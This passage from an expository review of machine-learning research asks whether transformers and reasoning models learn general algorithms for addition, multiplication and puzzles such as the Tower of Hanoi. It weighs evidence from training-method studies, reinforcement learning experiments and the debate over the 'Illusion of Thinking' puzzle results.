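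Subtracting 6 is a defensible answer, though. All four instructions add or subtract a fixed amount, so their order never matters in the 14 correct pairs. A rule that ignores order fits all the training data, whereas applying the instructions in turn requires an exception for "3, then 4". Zhang and colleagues also trained each network with nine learning rates and kept the best result for each type of answer. Their figures are therefore better evidence of which solutions training can reach than of how often it reaches them.

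They found a similar advantage on other tests of language and reasoning. In those tests, however, they compared small starting weights and strong weight decay with large starting weights and weak weight decay, so the effects of the two settings are hard to separate. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) treats the two settings as a single form of control and warns that this control may weaken a model's ability to memorize.

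More recent evidence suggests that starting weights can be too small. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, replaced the additions with random reorderings of 16 symbols, for which the order of the instructions usually matters. Two-layer transformers trained on 45 of the 64 possible pairs and were tested on the other 19. With starting weights at 1.1 times a base scale, all 12 networks got at least 84% right. At 0.5 times, only 8 of the 12 got more than half right within the training time.

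No starting scale was enough without weight decay, and the timing of weight decay mattered. Weight decay during the first quarter of training left accuracy on new pairs at 15%, while the same amount in the middle of training raised it to between 74% and 93%. Ali reports a sharp boundary, with average accuracy rising from 15% to 61% when weight decay started 100 steps later. But the main experiments used three networks per setting, and an average of 61% could mean that two succeeded and one failed. The boundary may therefore be a gradual change in the chance of success, as in Zhao and colleagues' results. The timing effect didn't extend to grokking in modular arithmetic, where constant weight decay worked faster.

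The results for Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks were also mixed. When both layers started with very large weights, nearly all the networks were single-stage. With very small starting weights, about half were two-stage, and at sizes in between, the two-stage share went up and down. Small starting weights may prevent some poor solutions, but they don't reliably produce the general one.

### Repeating one block

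A researcher can also design the network to reuse one step, which is part of what a general algorithm does. An ordinary network has separate weights in each layer and may learn a different step in each. A recurrent network can apply one block of layers repeatedly, with the same weights each time. After training, it can run the block more times on harder problems.

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) compared recurrent networks, which reuse one block of layers, with ordinary networks on the light-switch task (tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even). They trained the networks on sequences of 32 bits and tested them on sequences of 40. With 44 layers, the recurrent networks got 31% of the sequences right and the ordinary ones 25%, so sharing weights made little difference by itself. Running the block more times than in training raised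 the recurrent networks' accuracy above 90%.

The same method worked for mazes. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 repetitions of the block solved about half of 13 × 13 mazes, and five more repetitions raised this share to over 70%. But many more repetitions often made the answers worse, a problem researchers call "overthinking".

To prevent this, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, gave the block a fresh copy of the problem at every repetition:

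new state = block(old state, problem)

This way, the network can recover information that earlier repetitions have damaged. They also changed the training by running the block a random number of times, treating the result as a new starting point, and teaching the network to improve it over another random number of repetitions. The network then can't rely on a step that works only at, say, the fifth repetition.

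With both changes, networks trained on 32 inputs could handle 512, and networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes could solve 59 × 59 and even 201 × 201 mazes. These increases are far larger than those Schwarzschild and colleagues achieved. They also suggest why repetition alone was not enough, since a block can learn a step that works for 20 repetitions but gradually makes the answer worse after that.

Sharing weights between layers likewise allowed Wang and colleagues' transformers to combine facts that had never appeared in a training conclusion.

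### Lining up the digits

For long addition, the network also has to find the right digits. If the units come first and the network can identify which digits share a column, each step has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs (two digits and a carry). Short sums contain all of them, so the only new difficulty in a longer sum is keeping track of the columns.

Ordinary position codes make this hard because they number the tokens from the start of the problem. The two units digits in 12 + 34 get different codes, and the distance between them changes with the lengths of the numbers. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) introduces "Abacus Embeddings", which restart the numbering at each number so that all digits in the same column get the same code.

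Training on 20-digit numbers would normally use only the first 20 or so codes. McLeish and colleagues therefore started the numbering at a random point between 1 and 100 for each batch of training examples, so that the codes for high positions also appeared in training even though the numbers were short.

With these codes, ordinary transformers trained on up to 20 digits averaged 92.9% on longer sums of up to 100 digits. Repeating one block and giving it the problem at every repetition raised the average to 99.1%. The best networks could also add 120-digit numbers. This is about as far as the codes allow, because a 21-digit answer that starts at position 100 ends at position 120. Networks trained with this range have no trained codes for positions past 120, so they can't add arbitrarily long numbers even if they have learned the right step for each column, and a wider range of starting points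 would only raise the limit.

McLeish and colleagues report fairly consistent results across runs, unlike Zhou and colleagues, who gave their networks column labels in the text. But McLeish and colleagues averaged only three runs per setting, so even if one run in five failed, all three would succeed about half the time.

These results support the suggestion that Jelassi and colleagues' multiplication networks needed long examples mainly to learn where digits go. They also show how much of the solution a researcher may have to supply. The Abacus codes line up the columns, the digit order makes each carry available in time, and the repeated block makes the network reuse its weights. The network still has to learn the step it repeats, but its accuracy is weaker evidence that it can discover column addition than the same accuracy would be without that help.

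*ALTA* (2024) shows that a transformer with a repeated block can in principle represent the complete procedure. The researchers wrote an addition program by hand and translated it into network weights. It needs N + 2 layers to add N-digit numbers and was correct on every sum they tested, up to 50 digits. The parts of the program needed to add numbers of up to three digits are enough for numbers of any length. Short sums can therefore use every part of a general algorithm, even if training on them doesn't lead a network to find it.

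*DART* (2026) addresses the training side of this problem and leaves the design of recurrent networks unchanged. It attributes their difficulty with harder instances to a severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions. Repeating a block guarantees that the network reuses a step, but training still has to find a step worth repeating, which is harder if invalid solutions are much more common.

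## Do taught steps and reinforcement learning yield general procedures?

Showing a network worked solutions during training can help it find the right step. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) describes a task where this turned almost complete failure into complete success.

They trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer to multiply two four-digit numbers. A network that saw only problems and answers got less than 1% of new products right, and so did a larger one with twelve layers. Another small network began with the intermediate steps written out. For 12 × 34, the text would be

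12 × 34 = 48 + 360 (408) = 408

where 48 is 12 × 4, 360 is 12 × 30, and the number in brackets is the running total. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. This network got 100% of new products right without writing any steps. Researchers call the method implicit chain of thought.

Ordinary training sometimes does better than this. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%. But comparing two small networks, one that succeeds and one that fails, makes it easier to see what the failing one lacks.

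### Why the middle digits stay wrong

Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting with 0 for the units. Each digit of the product then comes from a running sum:

running sum for column *k* = all products *a_i* × *b_j* with *i* + *j* = *k*, plus the carry from column *k* − 1

written digit = running sum mod 10

next carry = running sum ÷ 10, rounded down

For 12 × 34, column 0 has 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 has 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the network should write 0 and carry 1. Column 2 has 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the product is 408.

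With four-digit factors, the columns differ greatly in how much they depend on:

| Column | Products in the column | Products that can affect the digit | Learned in ordinary training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 1 | 1 | early |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | early |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | later |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | no |
| 4 | 3 | 13 | no |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | no |
| 6 | 1 | 16 | no |
| 7 (leading digit) | 0 | 16 | early |

The leading digit is easy despite its 16 products, probably because it depends mostly on the rough sizes of the two factors. A few rules based on those sizes would therefore get it right most of the time.

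Once the network has learned the outer digits, nearly all the remaining error comes from the middle ones, and further training doesn't reduce it. Accuracy was the same after 60 passes through the data as after 13. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a point from which small changes to the weights don't help. They don't prove why the network gets stuck there, but a likely reason is that finding one of the four products in column 3 barely reduces the error, because the other three and the carry can still change the last digit of the sum to almost anything. The product of many +1s and −1s is hard to learn for the same reason.

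The researchers confirmed the missing dependencies by changing one digit of a problem at a time and measuring how the logits for each digit of the answer changed. In the unsuccessful network, changing some of the digits that determine the answer's middle digits had no effect on the logits for those middle digits, whereas in the successful network it had the expected effect.

### Storing pairs of digits

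The successful network collects the products in two stages. At each position, a first-layer head attends to a pair of digits, one from each factor, and stores information about the pair there. When the network generates the answer, second-layer heads attend to the earlier positions that hold the required pairs.

Column 2 needs the products *a*₂*b*₀, *a*₁*b*₁ and *a*₀*b*₂, and a carry from the columns to its right. The network stores the digit pair for the first product at the position of *b*₀ and the pairs for the other two at the position of *b*₂. At the position of the answer's first digit, it stores two other pairs that help determine the carry. Two second-layer heads read all three positions.

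Bai and colleagues call the stored items partial products, but an attention head can only mix what it reads:

stored vector = α × (vector for *a_i*) + (1 − α) × (vector for *b_j*)

where α is the share of attention on *a_i*. This identifies the two digits without multiplying them. Some other part of the network, presumably a feed-forward layer, still has to turn 3 and 4 into 12.

The network also represents digits with waves of periods 2, 5 and 10, as Kantamneni and Tegmark found in language models. These waves explain 99% of the variation in the last layer and 84% in the digits' initial vectors. The 84% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because six adjustable terms would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random numbers.

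All of these results come from four-digit factors. They show that the network learned the right dependencies, but they don't establish that its method works at other lengths, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. Two *n*-digit factors have *n*² pairs of digits. The problem and its answer together take up about 4*n* positions, so if each of the four first-layer heads stores one pair per position, there is room for about 16*n* pairs. Beyond 16 digits, the pairs would outnumber the places to store them. Even at five digits, the network would need some way to determine where to store the new pairs.

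### Supplying the running sum

If the middle digits fail because the network never finds the running sum, supplying it should be enough. Bai and colleagues tested this by adding a second target to ordinary training. At each digit of the answer, a linear readout from two second-layer heads had to predict the running sum:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average squared error of the predicted running sums

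where λ sets the weight of the second target. With this addition, the two-layer network got 99% of products right and never saw a written step. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inward, finishing with column 5.

A probe also recovered the running sum more accurately from the network trained with disappearing steps than from the unsuccessful network, but the effect of the added target is stronger evidence that the sum matters. The network trained with this target also stored pairs of digits, but one of its heads attended at once to all the digits needed for a column. The two successful networks may therefore not use exactly the same method.

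Both forms of help required someone who already knew how to multiply, because the worked solutions and the running sum each gave the network an intermediate result of the standard procedure. The Abacus codes similarly gave addition networks the column alignment.

### Rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning needs a way to check answers, but nobody has to write out the steps. A language model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the results, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead learns to reproduce solutions it is given.

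Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task. In the game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, the prompt said that they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The navigation task switched from directions such as "north" to directions such as "left". The researchers used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and gave it each task both as text and as images:

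| Test with the new rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

(The navigation figures count single steps, not whole routes.)

Supervised fine-tuning made the model perform worse under the new rule in every case. The model could take a shortcut and ignore the rule in the prompt, because "a king is worth 10" fits every training example. In navigation, its performance may have collapsed simply because it kept answering "north" when only "left" and "right" were allowed.

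Reinforcement learning avoided this damage, but a model that solves 15% of hands hasn't learned a reliable procedure for the game. During this training, the model could revise its answers after messages from the checker. Allowing more revisions improved generalization, so practice at correcting mistakes may explain part of the gain.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) cites evidence that supervised training on another model's solutions can match or beat reinforcement learning in some cases, so the contrast in its title is too simple. The paper proposes closing the remaining gap by filtering the training data.

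### From easy problems to harder ones

A new rule for kings changes the game without making it larger. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested harder instances directly, using 40 templates that generate mathematics problems of adjustable difficulty. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on the two easiest levels and tested it on the next level.

The results depended heavily on the type of problem. On one kind of logic puzzle, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 points at the trained levels and 53 at the harder one. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 at the harder one. For greatest common factors, accuracy at level 3 rose from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% after training on levels 1 to 4.

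The last result is revealing because the task has a well-known general algorithm. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats. For 21,385 and 2,961, one of the benchmark's examples, it takes three divisions:

21,385 = 7 × 2,961 + 658

2,961 = 4 × 658 + 329

658 = 2 × 329 + 0

The answer is 329. The benchmark sets the difficulty level by the size of the answer, but a larger common factor doesn't by itself add any steps. Dividing both numbers by 329 gives 65 and 9, which need the same three divisions, with the same quotients, as the original pair. A model that had learned Euclid's method would only need to divide longer numbers reliably. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model hadn't learned the method or couldn't do the divisions.

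Training the model on two skills separately seldom enabled it to solve problems that required both. Its accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that looked familiar but needed a new approach. On problems of this kind that involved finding the rank of a matrix, the model had done unusually well before training and got worse afterwards.

Sun and colleagues also examined the errors that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, made in finding matrix rank, a task with a standard step-by-step method. In the model's incorrect solutions, the share of text devoted to calculation fell from about 65% at the easiest level to below 40% at level 7, while guesses about the answer became more common. Its calculations were more accurate at the harder levels, so these failures don't seem to come from accumulated arithmetic errors. However, the analysis relied on another language model to classify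 the steps, and it left out correct solutions, in which DeepSeek-R1 may have calculated more.

### New procedures or better use of old ones?

Reinforcement learning might mainly make a model more consistent at what it can already do. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) summarize the evidence for this view before arguing against it. Yue and colleagues found that trained models outperform their original versions on a single attempt, but the original versions match or even overtake them when both get many attempts.

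If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem with probability *p* = 2% on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Training that raises *p* to 90% is very useful, but the model could already produce the right solution before that training.

Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format rather than from better problem solving. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short training runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised accuracy on the harder MATH-500. The gain was 13 percentage points under strict marking, which requires the right answer format, but only 3 under lenient marking, so most of what carried over was the format. The model components whose activity rose most closely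 with reward responded mainly to paragraph breaks, formatting and the boundaries between steps. Longer training could have a different effect.

Training can still make longer problems solvable by making a model more reliable at a procedure it already has. Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time. On a problem with 500 steps, it has a 0.5% chance of producing at least one perfect solution in 128 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99.9% per step, it succeeds on 61% of single attempts. The training would appear to have created a new ability, even though the model already had the procedure.

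To find a clearer case of new learning, Sun and colleagues adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which a player builds a small machine that accepts or rejects strings of colors, and invented a new notation for the machines. In one family of puzzles, the machine must accept strings that contain a given sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts.

Rewarding only complete solutions taught the model nothing, because the training method learns by comparing attempts and cannot do so usefully when all of them fail. The researchers therefore started with partial credit for each test case that a machine handled correctly. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps before its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly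 100%.

They call this grokking, but the small networks memorized a table before learning the rule, whereas here accuracy was close to zero even on the training puzzles until the jump. A jump like this can happen without a sudden discovery. Suppose each training step raises the log odds of success in proportion to the current success rate, because the model learns only from successes. Getting from 0.01% to 1% then takes over 90 times as long as getting from 1% to 90%. The model could have found the winning strategy early and spent most of the training learning to use it more often.

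The result is still good evidence against the strongest form of the sharpening view, since partial credit led the model to solutions it had never produced in 128 attempts. Partial credit failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never found a complete solution. Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were similar in structure. Puzzles about matching patterns helped, while equally hard ones that treated colors as binary digits didn't.

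The Manufactoria test puzzles came from the same family as the training puzzles, so they weren't harder instances. To test harder instances, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on the basic level, it solved 70–85% of new basic problems, 50–75% at the next level, 15–50% at the one after, and less than 10% at the hardest level tested. It did better at combining skills, solving 60–70% of problems that mixed two features it had only seen separately.

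The decline on harder problems is consistent with two explanations. The model may have learned programs suited to simple cases, since a correct simulator should work at every level. Or it may have learned programs that have the right structure but compute collisions slightly imprecisely. Harder problems have more collisions, and a small numerical error grows with each one.

### Puzzles that grow

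Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and reinforcement learning is a major part of their training. The largest dispute about how they handle harder instances began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules.

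In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at around eight, and with more disks their accuracy fell to zero. Including the solution method in the prompt made no difference. Near the number of disks at which accuracy reached zero, the models also started writing shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones.

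Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked problem-solving abilities that generalize. But a model that follows the right procedure with occasional slips would also collapse. If it gets each move right 99.73% of the time, then

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.002% |

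The collapse looks sudden because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Slips would also explain why giving the model the solution method didn't help, since a model that already knows the method gains nothing from reading it again. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, which treats the result as a serious blow to these models, concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

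Random slips at a constant rate don't fully explain the errors, because the first mistake should then come at about the same move whatever the number of disks. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks, but after move 100 with ten. It could complete the 31 moves for five disks, yet it failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves, usually going wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would suggest that the model has learned solutions to particular puzzles rather than a general method for planning.

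Critics also objected to the test itself. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the study confused limits on reasoning with limits on output and included impossible puzzles. The second objection is correct. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), *N* pairs of people can cross the river in a boat for *k* only if

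*k* ≥ 4 or *N* ≤ 2*k* − 1

The study used a three-person boat for larger groups, and six or more pairs can never cross with it. The three-pair puzzle can be solved, so the failure on it still counts.

The output limit matters less for the Tower of Hanoi. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes only 2,550 tokens, and the solution first exceeds the limit at 13 disks. Models that write out the moves several times while thinking would reach the limit with fewer disks, but not with eight.

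### Puzzle tests in 2026

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the length of the solution from the number of disks. The model always gets ten disks and has to write only the first *c* moves, where *c* varies. The disks have random labels, so the model can't recite a familiar list of moves. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, and the curve matched a model in which small errors accumulate. The same was true of Dziri and colleagues' task of choosing non-adjacent numbers, even when the prompt included the algorithm.

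This makes accumulated error more plausible, but a good fit to the curve can't establish it, because in long addition the two-column shortcut for carries produces almost the same curve as column addition with random errors.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy again dropped sharply, often by more than 50%. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and gains on one puzzle didn't carry over to others.

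They interpret sudden collapse as a sign of brittle heuristics because they assume a real algorithm would get worse gradually. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi, in which errors accumulate from move to move, predicts a sharp collapse for an unreliable algorithm too. The failure to carry gains from one puzzle to another is better evidence of separate solutions. However, it concerns different tasks, not larger instances of the same one, so a model could still have a general procedure for the Tower of Hanoi and none for Sudoku.

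The set-up in *LEAD* (2026) could help distinguish these explanations. In one condition, the model receives the solution method and writes the whole sequence of moves. In another, it receives only the current position and writes a single move, then starts afresh with the next position. If a model gets single moves right but fails on the whole sequence, it has probably learned the step but failed to keep track of its place in the long text.

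All three tests date from the first months of 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. There seem to be no comparable results for those models on the same puzzles, so the collapses of 2025 and early 2026 don't show at what puzzle size current models fail, or whether they fail on any puzzle whose solution fits in their output.

### What a high score leaves open

A high benchmark score is weaker evidence about whether a model has learned a general procedure than a low score seems to be. Claude Opus 5 made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, but Anthropic hasn't explained how. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests reinforcement learning on similar puzzles as one possible explanation, because the benchmark's format was public before Anthropic finished developing the model. Such training could teach a general way to explore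 new puzzles or many strategies for this kind of puzzle, and either would raise the score.

It is also unclear how a model solves the Tower of Hanoi with twelve disks. It might apply one rule at every move or repeat long stretches of a solution it has seen. It might also write a program and run it, in which case the procedure is general but the network doesn't carry it out. Bai and colleagues similarly note that recent commercial models that multiply long numbers correctly may be using tools.

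Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers can't distinguish a shortcut from a general procedure when both give the right answer. On random three-digit sums, the two-column shortcut would almost always earn the full reward. Training would do little to replace it unless the problems included enough long carries or the model could earn partial credit for correct carries.

The model's written steps give us more to examine than the answer alone, but like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1, they may not show how the model reached the answer. We know which digits the multiplication networks read, where they store them and which intermediate result was missing. Nobody has traced a reasoning model's solution to a large puzzle in comparable detail.
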